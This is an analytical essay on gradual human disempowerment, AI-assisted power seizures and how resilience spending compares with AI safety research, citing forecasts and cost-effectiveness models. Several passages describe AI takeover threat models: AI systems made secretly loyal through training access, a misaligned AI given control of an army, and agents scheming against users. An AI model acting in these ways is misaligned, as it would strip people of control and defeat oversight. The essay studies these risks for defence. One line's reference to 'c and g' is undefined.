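Governments have listened to citizens partly because they need their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which rely largely on income such as oil revenue. Their rulers can more easily ignore most citizens and buy the loyalty of the elite and the army.

AI could put many governments in that position. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government collects 100 units of tax, 80 of them from ordinary people. If half of those people refused to pay, it would lose 40% of its revenue. Once AI does most of the work, the government might collect 400 units, with only 10 from ordinary people. The same refusal would then cost it just over 1% of its revenue. It could afford to give everyone more than before, but it would lose very little by ignoring ordinary people.

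Governments also need people to enforce their orders. In August 1991, hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union and failed partly because an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building. Autonomous weapons might carry out such an order, and AI surveillance could identify the organisers of a protest before it began.

Elections could continue while people lost control to AI systems. Politicians might ask these systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean, until the politicians did little besides sign the laws.

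Kulveit and colleagues warn that the obvious remedy, taxing AI companies and sharing the money, would leave citizens dependent on the government for their income while the government depended less and less on them.

### A small group with AI instead of an army

These changes could happen without anyone planning them, but they would also help someone who wanted to seize power. A coup normally needs thousands of soldiers and officials to cooperate, or at least not to resist. A president, a general or the head of an AI company might need far fewer if AI systems did those jobs and obeyed one person. Someone with access to the systems' training could even make them secretly loyal before the army bought them.

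AI could also make the resulting regime last longer. Suppose a dictatorship has a 2% chance of falling each year. Its chance of lasting a century is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. If AI policing cut the yearly chance to 0.1%, the regime would have about a 90% chance of lasting a century. Even then, it would probably fall within 1,000 years, so lock-in requires a yearly chance very close to zero. Anything that keeps the chance above that level, such as soldiers who can refuse orders, works against lock-in.

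A seizure of power by people could also turn into an AI takeover. Plotters who use AI instead of relying on other people have few people left to check what the AI is doing. If the AI is misaligned, they may have given it control of the army.

### Many small harms and one shock

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a slow route to catastrophe that still ends in a disaster. Kasirzadeh contrasts "decisive" risks, in which an abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI ends humanity's prospects, with "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse.

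Her example is set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have ruined public debate, and badly secured household devices let hackers into larger networks. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and people who no longer trust any source of information can't agree on how to respond. Regional conflicts grow into wars.

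*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats this and gradual disempowerment as a single pathway. The two overlap but lead to different expectations.

| | Gradual disempowerment | Accumulative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions beforehand | Work well, perhaps better than today | Fail more often and recover less fully |
| Need for a shock | None | A shock sets off the collapse |
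| Why people can't recover | Institutions no longer need them | Failures spread faster than people can repair them |
| Value of backup power and restart plans | Little | Potentially decisive |

Ordinary resilience therefore matters much more in Kasirzadeh's account. If engineers could restore power within a day, the attack in her example might not bring down the markets. Restoring trust would take longer, but it would also help with the next shock.

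Kasirzadeh's account is weakest on whether the collapse would be permanent. She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as Covid-19 showed. The pandemic showed that a crisis can spread quickly, but the world economy was growing again in 2021, and Rodriguez thought extinction very unlikely even after a disaster that killed 90% of people. The collapse in Kasirzadeh's example would be a global catastrophe, but she would need a further reason to think that survivors could never rebuild.

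Preparing for shocks could also distract people from slower losses. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario, set around 2049, in which governments rush relief to collapsing industries while people's economic influence keeps shrinking. The scenario is hypothetical, but officials do find it easier to justify spending on a blackout than on a gradual loss with no clear date.

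### Keeping the ability to take decisions back

The measures that could help against gradual disempowerment are mostly institutional. Bernardi and colleagues apply their scheme to organisations that let AI make high-stakes decisions:

- For avoidance, regulators can keep AI out of certain roles until it has proved trustworthy, much as they require trials of new medicines.
- For defence, laws can require human oversight, as a US bill proposed for nuclear launches in 2023. Auditors can check important AI decisions before anyone acts on them, and testers can try to slip bad decisions past the auditors.
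- As a remedy, a government agency can remove harmful AI decision-makers from critical roles, much as antitrust agencies act against companies that harm consumers.

Removing an AI from a job requires people who can do the job without it. For example, a ministry might have let AI decide benefit claims for ten years when a court finds that the system treats some claimants unfairly and orders the ministry to stop using it. If no one on the staff knows how to decide a claim, obeying the order would leave millions of people without money, and the judges would probably back down. But if people still handle a tenth of the claims, they can train others and take over within months.

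*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a similar loss for one person who takes advice from an AI. Under the model's assumptions, as the person relies more on the AI, they can be sure of achieving less through their own choices, even if their goals never change. The ministry in the example still wants to treat claimants fairly but can no longer do so without the AI.

A court also needs to be able to catch mistakes the ministry missed. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) attributes humanity's past resilience to having many parts that don't all fail in the same way. If judges used the same AI model as the ministry, a flaw that misled the officials might mislead the judges too. Judges could use a different model, or decide some cases without one.

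Dispersing control of AI makes a coup harder, but more owners of powerful AI could mean more competition, which drives gradual disempowerment. A single world authority could slow the race, but its leaders would be well placed to seize power. Dividing control inside each government or company avoids much of this trade-off because it adds checks without adding competitors. For example, an army could require approval from parliament and the courts before anyone changed whom its AI systems obey.

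Time limits make decisions easier to reverse. If an AI system's authority expires every three years, its supporters have to win a vote to renew it, so its opponents don't have to win one to remove it, perhaps after a ministry has come to depend on the system. Legislators might renew the authority without much thought, so a time limit works best if the ministry must first show that it could manage without the system.

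### Are these measures just prevention?

Someone who thinks resilience is useless against the worst AI failures could accept all of these proposals and call them prevention. That label is largely right for the first two groups in Bernardi and colleagues' scheme. Keeping AI out of certain roles, for example, stops loss of control from starting.

A rule that a person must approve each decision does little once officials sign whatever the AI proposes, but trained caseworkers, usable records and an expiry date would still help people take the decisions back. Because these measures help after prevention has failed, they are recovery measures, even though there has been no disaster.

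Resilience and recovery measures have to be in place before anyone needs them. Bernardi and colleagues warn that some harms may become irreversible if left unchecked even temporarily, and that mass unemployment would be harder to deal with than the first stages of automation. A ministry can't easily rehire caseworkers who left ten years ago.

### Would competition wear them away?

Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps. The more a limit holds a company back, the more the company gains by getting around it, and a country that accepts such limits may fall behind one that doesn't.

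Suppose two countries start with equally large economies. One keeps people in charge and grows by 3% a year, while the other hands control to AI and grows by 5%. After 30 years, the first economy is 56% as large as the second. If the AI-run economy grows by 10% a year instead, the first ends up about a seventh as large, and the country that kept people in charge may struggle to defend itself.

The objection is therefore strongest against expensive limits. Having people check every financial trade would be ruinous if rivals didn't do the same, but keeping a tenth of a ministry's caseworkers would cost little. Democracies already pay for juries and elections without falling behind every country that lacks them. International agreements could make larger costs bearable, but the agreements would have to hold even as the gains from breaking them grew.

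Fallbacks are also easier to justify where AI often breaks down. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, every time an AI system fails, a company that can work without it benefits. If AI works as well as Kulveit and colleagues expect, staff kept as a fallback will look like waste year after year, and managers will be tempted to cut them. Competition would then remove the fallbacks that people need to stop using an AI that performs well but serves someone else's goals.

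### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both slow scenarios leave out resistance. Feedback in these scenarios only makes matters worse, but he argues that real societies notice what is happening and fight over it. The workers who lose their jobs this time may be highly skilled and good at organising. He also expects countries to diverge, with the European Union perhaps better able than the United States to cushion job losses. Fear of superhuman AI could even cause an upheaval that redirects or stops development before such AI exists.

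His historical examples are better evidence that people will resist than that they will succeed. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, but soldiers put them down and the machines stayed. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and won rules on studios' use of AI, but the studios still needed writers. Kulveit and colleagues consider what happens when workers are no longer needed, and they expect AI-equipped security forces to be able to stop a revolt.

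Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order and that people could still lose control permanently. If he is right, a smooth, unopposed decline is less likely, and opposition probably has the best chance while employers and armies still depend on people.

Some societies also look after people whose work they don't need. Pensioners have considerable political influence in most democracies, and Norway has remained democratic despite its oil wealth. But pensioners live among workers and soldiers who expect to grow old themselves. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it still taxes its citizens heavily. These cases suggest that good institutions can survive when they depend somewhat less on people, but in neither case has that dependence ended completely.

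### Trends that would support either side

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking labour's share of the economy, how many major corporate decisions AI makes, and how much money it spends unsupervised. Rising wages would be poor evidence against their argument, because in a simplified model they present, wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete. For states, more informative measures would be how much revenue still comes from ordinary people and whether governments still change course when voters object.

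Jedlička's view would gain support if strikes and elections kept producing lasting limits on AI, especially in countries whose rivals had no such limits. It would lose support if limits won this way disappeared within a few years wherever they cost money. Kasirzadeh's account would be more plausible if failures in one sector spread to others more often and each recovery took longer than the last.

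Individual conversations with AI give only indirect evidence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studies how people actually use language models, distinguishes disempowerment in particular situations from the more permanent and structural kind that Kulveit and colleagues describe. It suggests that the two could be linked if people working with AI produce work that reflects human values less well but still outcompete people working alone.

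The loss of human control may be especially hard to see in armed forces. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that this control could shrink too subtly for anyone to notice before people have ceded authority. It suggests tracking the same systems over long periods to detect such a trend.

Officers or officials might rarely overrule an AI because its advice is usually right or because they have stopped checking it, so a count of how often they overrule it would be ambiguous. Testers could plant a few seriously wrong recommendations among the real ones each year, with a safeguard to stop anyone from carrying them out. If officials caught fewer of them each year, human approval would be turning into a formality, even if the AI's real advice was improving.

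## What resilience spending buys compared with preventing AI failures

Keeping trained caseworkers on staff and planting errors to test officials costs money that could instead fund research on making AI systems safe. Which use does more good depends partly on how much AI risk comes from disasters that leave people able to recover, how far a given sum would reduce each kind of risk, and what others already spend. Researchers have estimated some of these quantities, and although most of the estimates are guesses, they help identify which assumptions most affect the comparison.

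### How often would an AI catastrophe end in extinction?

Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast the risks of both AI catastrophe and AI extinction. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament ran from June to October and its 169 participants included experts on various risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They wrote out their reasons, argued in teams and revised their forecasts.

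The tournament defined a catastrophe as more than 10% of humans dying within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. The table shows the median forecasts for AI by 2100. The last row is calculated by division.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction as a share of catastrophe | 18% | 25% |

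On these figures, at least three-quarters of AI catastrophes would leave survivors. Even so, AI catastrophes are more likely to end in extinction than those from other dangers. The superforecasters gave biological catastrophes a 1.8% chance and extinction from them about 0.01%, so fewer than one in a hundred would kill nearly everyone. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests that AI ranked highest for extinction because it can deliberately hunt down survivors. Some forecasters argued that extinction is less likely because millions of people live in very remote places, and an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them.

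The share of AI catastrophes expected to end in extinction also changes with the date. For 2030, the superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.01% and the chance of AI extinction at 0.0001%, which is a hundred times lower. They seem to have expected early AI disasters to be much easier to survive than later ones.

Dividing one median by another is only a rough guide, because the two medians can come from different people. Suppose three forecasters give these invented answers:

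| Forecaster | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0.8% | 80% |
| B | 2% | 0.1% | 5% |
| C | 10% | 1% | 10% |

Two of the three forecasters put the share of catastrophes that end in extinction at 10% or less, and none puts it close to 40%, even though the median forecasts of 2% for catastrophe and 0.8% for extinction suggest that figure.

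A bigger problem is that the definitions depend only on how many people die. A takeover that killed a fifth of humanity and left the rest under permanent AI rule would count as a catastrophe but not as extinction, although nobody would recover from it. A takeover that killed no one would count as neither. The figures therefore show how often people would survive a catastrophe, and they would recover less often than that. If half of the catastrophes with survivors were permanent takeovers, people could recover from only about 40% of all AI catastrophes.

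There are also reasons to doubt the forecasts. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely moved the experts and superforecasters towards each other, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. About 42% of the experts had attended meetings of effective altruists, a movement that takes AI risk seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Some participants complained of careless answers, such as giving an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050. Estimates can also depend heavily on how a question is worded. In a survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% under one wording and 1 in 15 million under another.

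AI has also changed a lot since the forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The superforecasters' median guess for the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, but training GPT-4 had probably cost about $60 million by early 2023. When the organisers asked them to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, their forecast of extinction by 2100 more than quadrupled, to 1%. One participant who had put the chance of extinction from AI at 22% wrote in 2023 that he would now put it in the thirties.

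The 2025 paper by Karger and colleagues reports the 2022 forecasts, so it isn't a newer estimate. A follow-up project in April and May 2023 covered a wider range of bad outcomes, including very low well-being as well as large falls in population. It recruited only 22 people, half sceptical about AI risk and half worried, because its purpose was to find out why the two groups disagreed.

### Resilient foods against AI safety research

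The most direct attempt to weigh the value of recovery measures against that of AI safety is *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022). It compares how much humanity's long-term prospects would gain from a dollar spent on foods that need little or no sunlight and from a dollar spent on AI safety research.

For the foods, they multiply the chance of a disaster by the share of humanity's future value that it would destroy and by the share of this loss that preparation would prevent. They then divide by the cost. The paper has two versions of the model. Anders Sandberg chose the inputs for one, and his average figures show how it works:

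- A full-scale nuclear war between Russia and the United States has a chance of about 0.5% a year.
- Preparation stays useful for about 75 years.
- Such a war would destroy 7% of the value of humanity's future.
- A research and planning programme costing $40 million would prevent 20% of that loss.

Multiplying 0.005 × 75 × 0.07 × 0.2 gives a gain of about 0.5% of the future's value for $40 million.

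For AI safety, the model uses an average estimate of about 5% for the chance that AGI destroys humanity's potential within 100 years. It assumes that about 500 researchers will be working on safety when dangerous systems arrive, and that doubling their work would avert another 3% of the bad outcomes. Each extra researcher would avert 3% ÷ 500, or 0.006%, of those outcomes. The model multiplies this by 1.4, because the first additions are worth more than the average one, and by 2.3, because each new researcher draws in others. Multiplying by the 5% risk gives a gain of about 0.001% of the future's value for each researcher, whose career costs $6 million.

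These averages make the foods about 75 times as cost-effective as AI safety research. The full model replaces each average with a range and draws thousands of random combinations, which gives a smaller advantage. The advantage probably shrinks because a few draws have very few safety researchers, which makes each additional researcher extremely valuable.

The table shows how many times as much good a dollar does when spent on foods rather than on preventing AI failures, and the share of draws in which foods did more good per dollar. David Denkenberger's version combines his own inputs with a survey of researchers.

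| Money spent on resilient foods | Denkenberger's version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| The next dollar, as of 2022 | 400 times (98%) | 100 times (99%) |
| The average dollar of the whole programme | 20 times (92%) | 10 times (97%) |
| The last dollar of the programme | 6 times (84%) | 4 times (93%) |

Every comparison is with AI safety research that has already received $3 billion. Denkenberger and colleagues think both the food programme and AI safety deserve more money, but they do not argue that the food programme should get more in total than AI safety.

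The percentages look more certain than they are because they cover only uncertainty within the model. Denkenberger and colleagues write that their confidence is significantly lowered by very large uncertainty about the model itself and about whether anyone can predict effects on the far future.

The authors also had a stake in the result. Denkenberger co-founded ALLFED, the main organisation working on these foods, though two of the paper's four authors have also published on AI safety. ALLFED sent its survey to 32 researchers and got eight replies, two of them from the paper's authors. Half of the replies came from people affiliated with ALLFED. The authors list these problems in the paper and acknowledge that they probably bias the results in favour of the foods.

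The two versions also differ widely on some inputs. Survey respondents estimated, on average, that a full-scale nuclear war would destroy 42% of humanity's potential, six times Sandberg's figure. For a sudden 10% fall in world food production, the survey's figure was 13% and Sandberg's was 0.03%, and nobody can check either number.

Denkenberger and colleagues tested the result by setting the food inputs to pessimistic values until AI safety came out ahead. This took three changes in Denkenberger's version and five in Sandberg's. They did not run the same test on the AI inputs, which are the ones an AI safety researcher would dispute. If doubling safety work would avert 30% of the bad outcomes instead of 3%, AI safety research would be ten times as valuable. In both versions, a dollar spent on it would then do more good than the last dollar spent on foods, but less than the next dollar spent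 on foods. Also putting the risk from AI at 50% instead of 5% would multiply the value of safety research by ten again. The next dollar spent on foods would then have no advantage in Sandberg's version and be only four times as valuable in Denkenberger's.

### Preparing to lose electricity and industry

The same four researchers made a similar comparison a year earlier in *Long-term Cost-effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021). They considered solar storms, electromagnetic pulses, cyberattacks and pandemics so severe that too few people come to work. This paper is more relevant to the dispute about AI, since AI could help cause a cyberattack or a pandemic. A draft also mentions that people might deliberately shut down the world's electricity to stop a rogue AI.

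The programme they assessed costs about $30 million. It would pay for plans, tests of farming without industry, and shortwave radios that would let people coordinate after the grid failed. It would not pay for hardening the grid. The draft estimates that protecting grids worldwide against solar storms and electromagnetic pulses alone would cost around $100 billion.

One version of the model drew partly on a poll at a 2018 effective altruism conference. In the draft, this version gives about 88% confidence that even the last dollar of the programme would do more good than a dollar spent on AI safety. Sandberg's version gives 50%. Both give about 99% confidence that the next dollar spent on the programme would do more good. Reversing the result required pessimistic values for four inputs in Sandberg's version and seven in the poll-based version.

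A reader of the draft objected that losing industry might improve humanity's long-term prospects, because building powerful AI requires supercomputers and much safety research does not. The reply was that a society without industry could support very few researchers, who would have to do mathematics on paper.

### What AI progress has done to the inputs

Both papers used a model of AI safety research that others built before ChatGPT, and several of its figures now look out of date. The 2022 paper estimated spending on AI safety at about $10 million a year. By February 2026, a single fund, the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, had more than £27 million ($34 million), according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

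As spending on safety grows, each extra dollar does less good. If the number of safety researchers had grown from 500 to 5,000 and doubling their work would still avert 3% of the bad outcomes, each extra researcher would avert about a tenth as much as before.

Earlier AGI, by contrast, would make food preparations less cost-effective relative to preventing AI failures. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that AGI would end the usefulness of these preparations, because it would either destroy humanity or provide much better ways to cope with a famine. If AGI arrived in ten years, Sandberg's 75 years of benefit would shrink to ten. The next dollar spent on foods would then be about 13 times as cost-effective as one spent on preventing AI failures, down from 100 times. The last dollar would be about half as cost-effective, down from 4 times.

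These corrections partly offset each other, so the original ratios are unreliable. But under most changes to the inputs, the first few million dollars spent in a neglected field can still be worth much more than the same sum spent in a crowded one.

Neither paper estimates how much resilience reduces the risk from AI. In the food model, nuclear winter and an AI catastrophe are entirely separate. The comparison can therefore support spending on preparation for nuclear winter, but it provides almost no evidence on whether a more resilient society is safer from an AI takeover.

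### A calculation that puts takeover in its place

A simpler calculation, using invented figures, can cover resilience to AI directly. Suppose that 70% of the existential risk from AI comes from takeover, 20% from slow loss of control, and 10% from disasters that people could usually recover from but might not. A broad resilience programme would cut each risk by a different percentage.

| Source of risk | Share of AI risk | Cut if defences barely affect takeover | Reduction in total risk | Cut if defences help against takeover | Reduction in total risk |
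|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 70% | 2% | 1.4% | 10% | 7% |
| Slow loss of control | 20% | 5% | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| Recoverable disasters | 10% | 50% | 5% | 50% | 5% |
| Total | 100% | | 7.4% | | 13% |

If the programme cuts takeover risk by 10% rather than 2%, its total benefit rises by 5.6 percentage points, nearly as much as the 6 points it gains from reducing slow loss of control and recoverable disasters combined. A small disagreement about how much the programme reduces takeover risk therefore changes the total as much as a large disagreement about pandemics.

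Someone who thinks resilience is useless against takeover would enter 0% in the first row and still get a total reduction of 6%. They would also have to dispute the shares of risk to conclude that the programme is nearly worthless. If recoverable disasters made up only 1% of the risk and takeover 79%, the total reduction would fall to 1.5%.

The programme could also raise the risk of takeover. Hardened data centres might keep a rogue AI running, or people who felt safe might neglect prevention. A 9% increase in takeover risk would add 6.3 points and cancel everything the programme achieved elsewhere.

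If the same money went to safety research that reduces only the risk of takeover, the research would have to cut that risk by more than 10.6% to beat the resilience programme in the less favourable case, and by more than 18.6% in the more favourable one. Nobody has measured either effect. A funder who expects safety research to cut takeover risk by 25% should prefer it in both cases, while one who expects a 5% cut should prefer resilience in both.

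The total size of AI risk does not affect whether resilience or prevention is the better programme. The tournament's experts thought AI extinction about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, yet the two groups could agree on the better programme if they accepted the same estimates of what share of the risk each one addresses and how much it reduces that share. They would still disagree about how much to spend on AI instead of nuclear war or malaria.

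### When the next dollar buys less

The calculation treats each programme as a single purchase, but funders usually decide where to send extra money. Denkenberger and colleagues assume logarithmic returns, which means that each doubling of total spending brings the same benefit. The value of the next dollar is then k ÷ S, where S is total spending so far and k measures how much benefit a given percentage increase in spending brings.

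Suppose that safety research has received $3 billion and a resilience programme $100 million. If both have the same k, meaning that they respond equally well to money, the next dollar does 30 times as much good in the resilience programme. If k is 30 times larger for safety research, the next dollar does equally well in either. The best way to split a fixed budget between two fields is in proportion to k, so if one field's k is nine times the other's, it should get 90% of the budget.

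This is an argument for spending something on resilience even if prevention is much more important. One reader of the industry paper argued that if society is willing to spend $3 billion to save the world from AI, it should be willing to pay $30 million for a 1% chance of saving it in another way.

The tournament gives some evidence that people think about AI in this way. The organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, and $50 billion if nobody were already spending money on catastrophic risks. Superforecasters gave AI the largest share of the extra $10,000. But in the survey after the tournament, they gave nuclear risk more of the $50 billion than AI, which suggests that they saw AI as underfunded at the time.

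Returns are not always logarithmic, though, because some measures may do little until they reach a threshold. A plan to restart the grid may be of little use until operators have radios that work without grid power, and a power station with only half the masks it needs may still have to close. Safety research could have a threshold too. If aligning a superhuman AI requires solving one very hard problem, solving most of it might save nobody. In such cases, spreading a budget thinly over many projects could achieve nothing.

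### Grilo's objection to funding every layer

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend investing significantly in prevention, response and resilience, because halving the chance that a disaster gets past any one of them halves the risk of extinction. Vasco Grilo, who writes about the cost-effectiveness of reducing catastrophic risks, objected that the risk of extinction may be the wrong thing to measure. He would instead measure the value of the lives saved across disasters of every size, including the effects on the long-term future.

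Severe disasters are much rarer than mild ones, and the last layer of defence matters only in the most severe. Grilo therefore expects prevention to deserve more money than response, and response more than the last layer.

Suppose one kind of disaster kills 10 million people and has a 1% chance of happening each year, while another kills 5 billion and has a 0.001% chance. The smaller one causes 100,000 expected deaths a year and the larger one 50,000. Protecting people from the smaller disaster takes priority if every life counts equally, but not if saving a life in the larger one is worth three times as much because it also makes recovery more likely.

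Grilo gives more weight to a life saved in a severe disaster, but he doesn't think this makes up for how rare such disasters are. Cotton-Barratt replied that the paper was deliberately limited to how to reduce extinction risk. He agreed that society as a whole should lean towards response and especially prevention, which also protect other things people value. But he thought it strangely indirect to estimate extinction risk from the number of lives saved.

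The paper and Grilo disagree less than they seem to. A foundation that cares only about existential risk can follow the paper's advice, while a health ministry has good reason to follow Grilo's. For AI, his objection applies most strongly to measures that help only after a near-total catastrophe, such as staffed shelters. It hardly weakens the case for secure software or stockpiles of masks, which help in small disasters as well as large ones.

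### Benefits that don't depend on AI

Many resilience measures would be worth paying for even if AI never threatened anyone's survival. Denkenberger and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that preparing for a sudden 10% fall in food production would save lives at $0.20 to $400 each. Using their own model, they estimate that AI safety research costs $16 to $12,000 per life saved, counting only people alive now. They give a range of $900 to $7,000 for the global health programmes that the charity evaluator GiveWell assesses. The food estimate comes from the field's supporters, but even if the true cost were ten times as high, such preparation would still compare well with most of these programmes.

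Governments and aid agencies could therefore fund such preparation from budgets that would never have gone to AI safety, so it wouldn't compete with prevention for money. The 2022 paper suggests humanitarian aid, which it estimates at about $30 billion a year, as a source because sudden rises in food prices hurt the poor most.

Frequent small AI accidents are another reason to spend on resilience. Jackson cites a 2026 survey by the consulting firm Deloitte in which only one in five companies already using AI said they had mature rules for managing autonomous agents. Suppose AI brings a country benefits worth $100 billion a year and accidents costing $30 billion. Spending $5 billion a year to halve the cost of accidents would leave the country $10 billion better off annually. That gain could justify the spending even if AI posed no existential risk.

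These benefits strengthen the case for resilience without showing that it reduces existential risk. They also lead funders to favour measures that help in ordinary years. Cleaner air in schools prevents colds every winter, but a refuge that nobody needs for a century has no such benefit.

### What funders have committed

The largest pledge is the OpenAI Foundation's October 2025 promise of $25 billion, which covers both health and AI resilience. The foundation is a non-profit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) values that stake at around $130 billion and reports that the foundation gave away only about $7.6 million in 2024.

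The OpenAI Foundation has not published a deadline for its pledge or said how much of it will go to resilience. In March 2026, it said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year, divided between life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes. Some of the largest grants so far are for medicine. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets, after an earlier $100 million for work on diseases such as Alzheimer's.

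Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the resilience programme. Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, writes that it is finalising more than $130 million in grants. That is 17 times what the Foundation gave to all causes in 2024, but only about 0.5% of the $25 billion. He names four areas, which would do quite different things to AI risk:

- **Biology** covers making dangerous materials harder to get, detecting outbreaks early, and improving protective equipment, indoor air and medicines. These measures work against many pathogens and act on c and g.
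- **Cybersecurity** is aimed at important organisations that can't afford to defend themselves as well as large companies can.
- **Model safety** pays for alignment research and independent testing of AI systems. Under the definitions used here, this is prevention.
- **Young people** covers research on how AI affects children's learning and relationships, which has little to do with existential risk.

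Zaremba gives no figures for the separate areas, so the amount going to resilience in the narrower sense could be well below $130 million.

In September 2026, OpenAI itself made a separate commitment of $1 billion in AI tools, training and technical support to help defend essential services against cyberattacks, starting in the United States (The Straits Times, *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*, 2026). A hospital that receives free use of a model is safer only if it has staff to act on what the model finds, and the $1 billion may overstate what the help costs OpenAI. The company is also paying to reduce a danger that its own products increase. Earlier in the year, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* also offered access to a product, in this case a specialised biology model for vetted developers and US government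 partners.

AI companies also support research jointly. The grants listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* cover both resilience and prevention. One went to the California Institute of Technology for detecting biological threats, and another to Apollo Research for monitoring AI agents that might be scheming against their users.

Government spending is harder to count. The Alignment Project is a public fund for prevention, and Business Today reports that its individual grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million. But much government spending on resilience appears in ordinary budgets for hospitals, power grids and vaccines, without being labelled as protection from AI. American schools, for example, could spend part of $122 billion on ventilation. Even a tenth of that would be about $12 billion, twelve times what OpenAI has promised for cyberdefence.

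AI companies' own spending on model safety is missing from these figures as well. Zaremba calls it substantial but gives no figure. Without that figure, nobody can calculate the ratio of global prevention spending to resilience spending, which the argument from diminishing returns depends on.

Most of the announced resilience money goes to biology and cybersecurity. In the worked example, it would mostly reduce the risk from recoverable disasters, and would reduce the risk of takeover only as far as secure computers and early detection hinder an AI. None of Zaremba's four areas covers food production without sunlight, staffed shelters or practice at running a region without the internet, so strengthening the last layer will require other funding.
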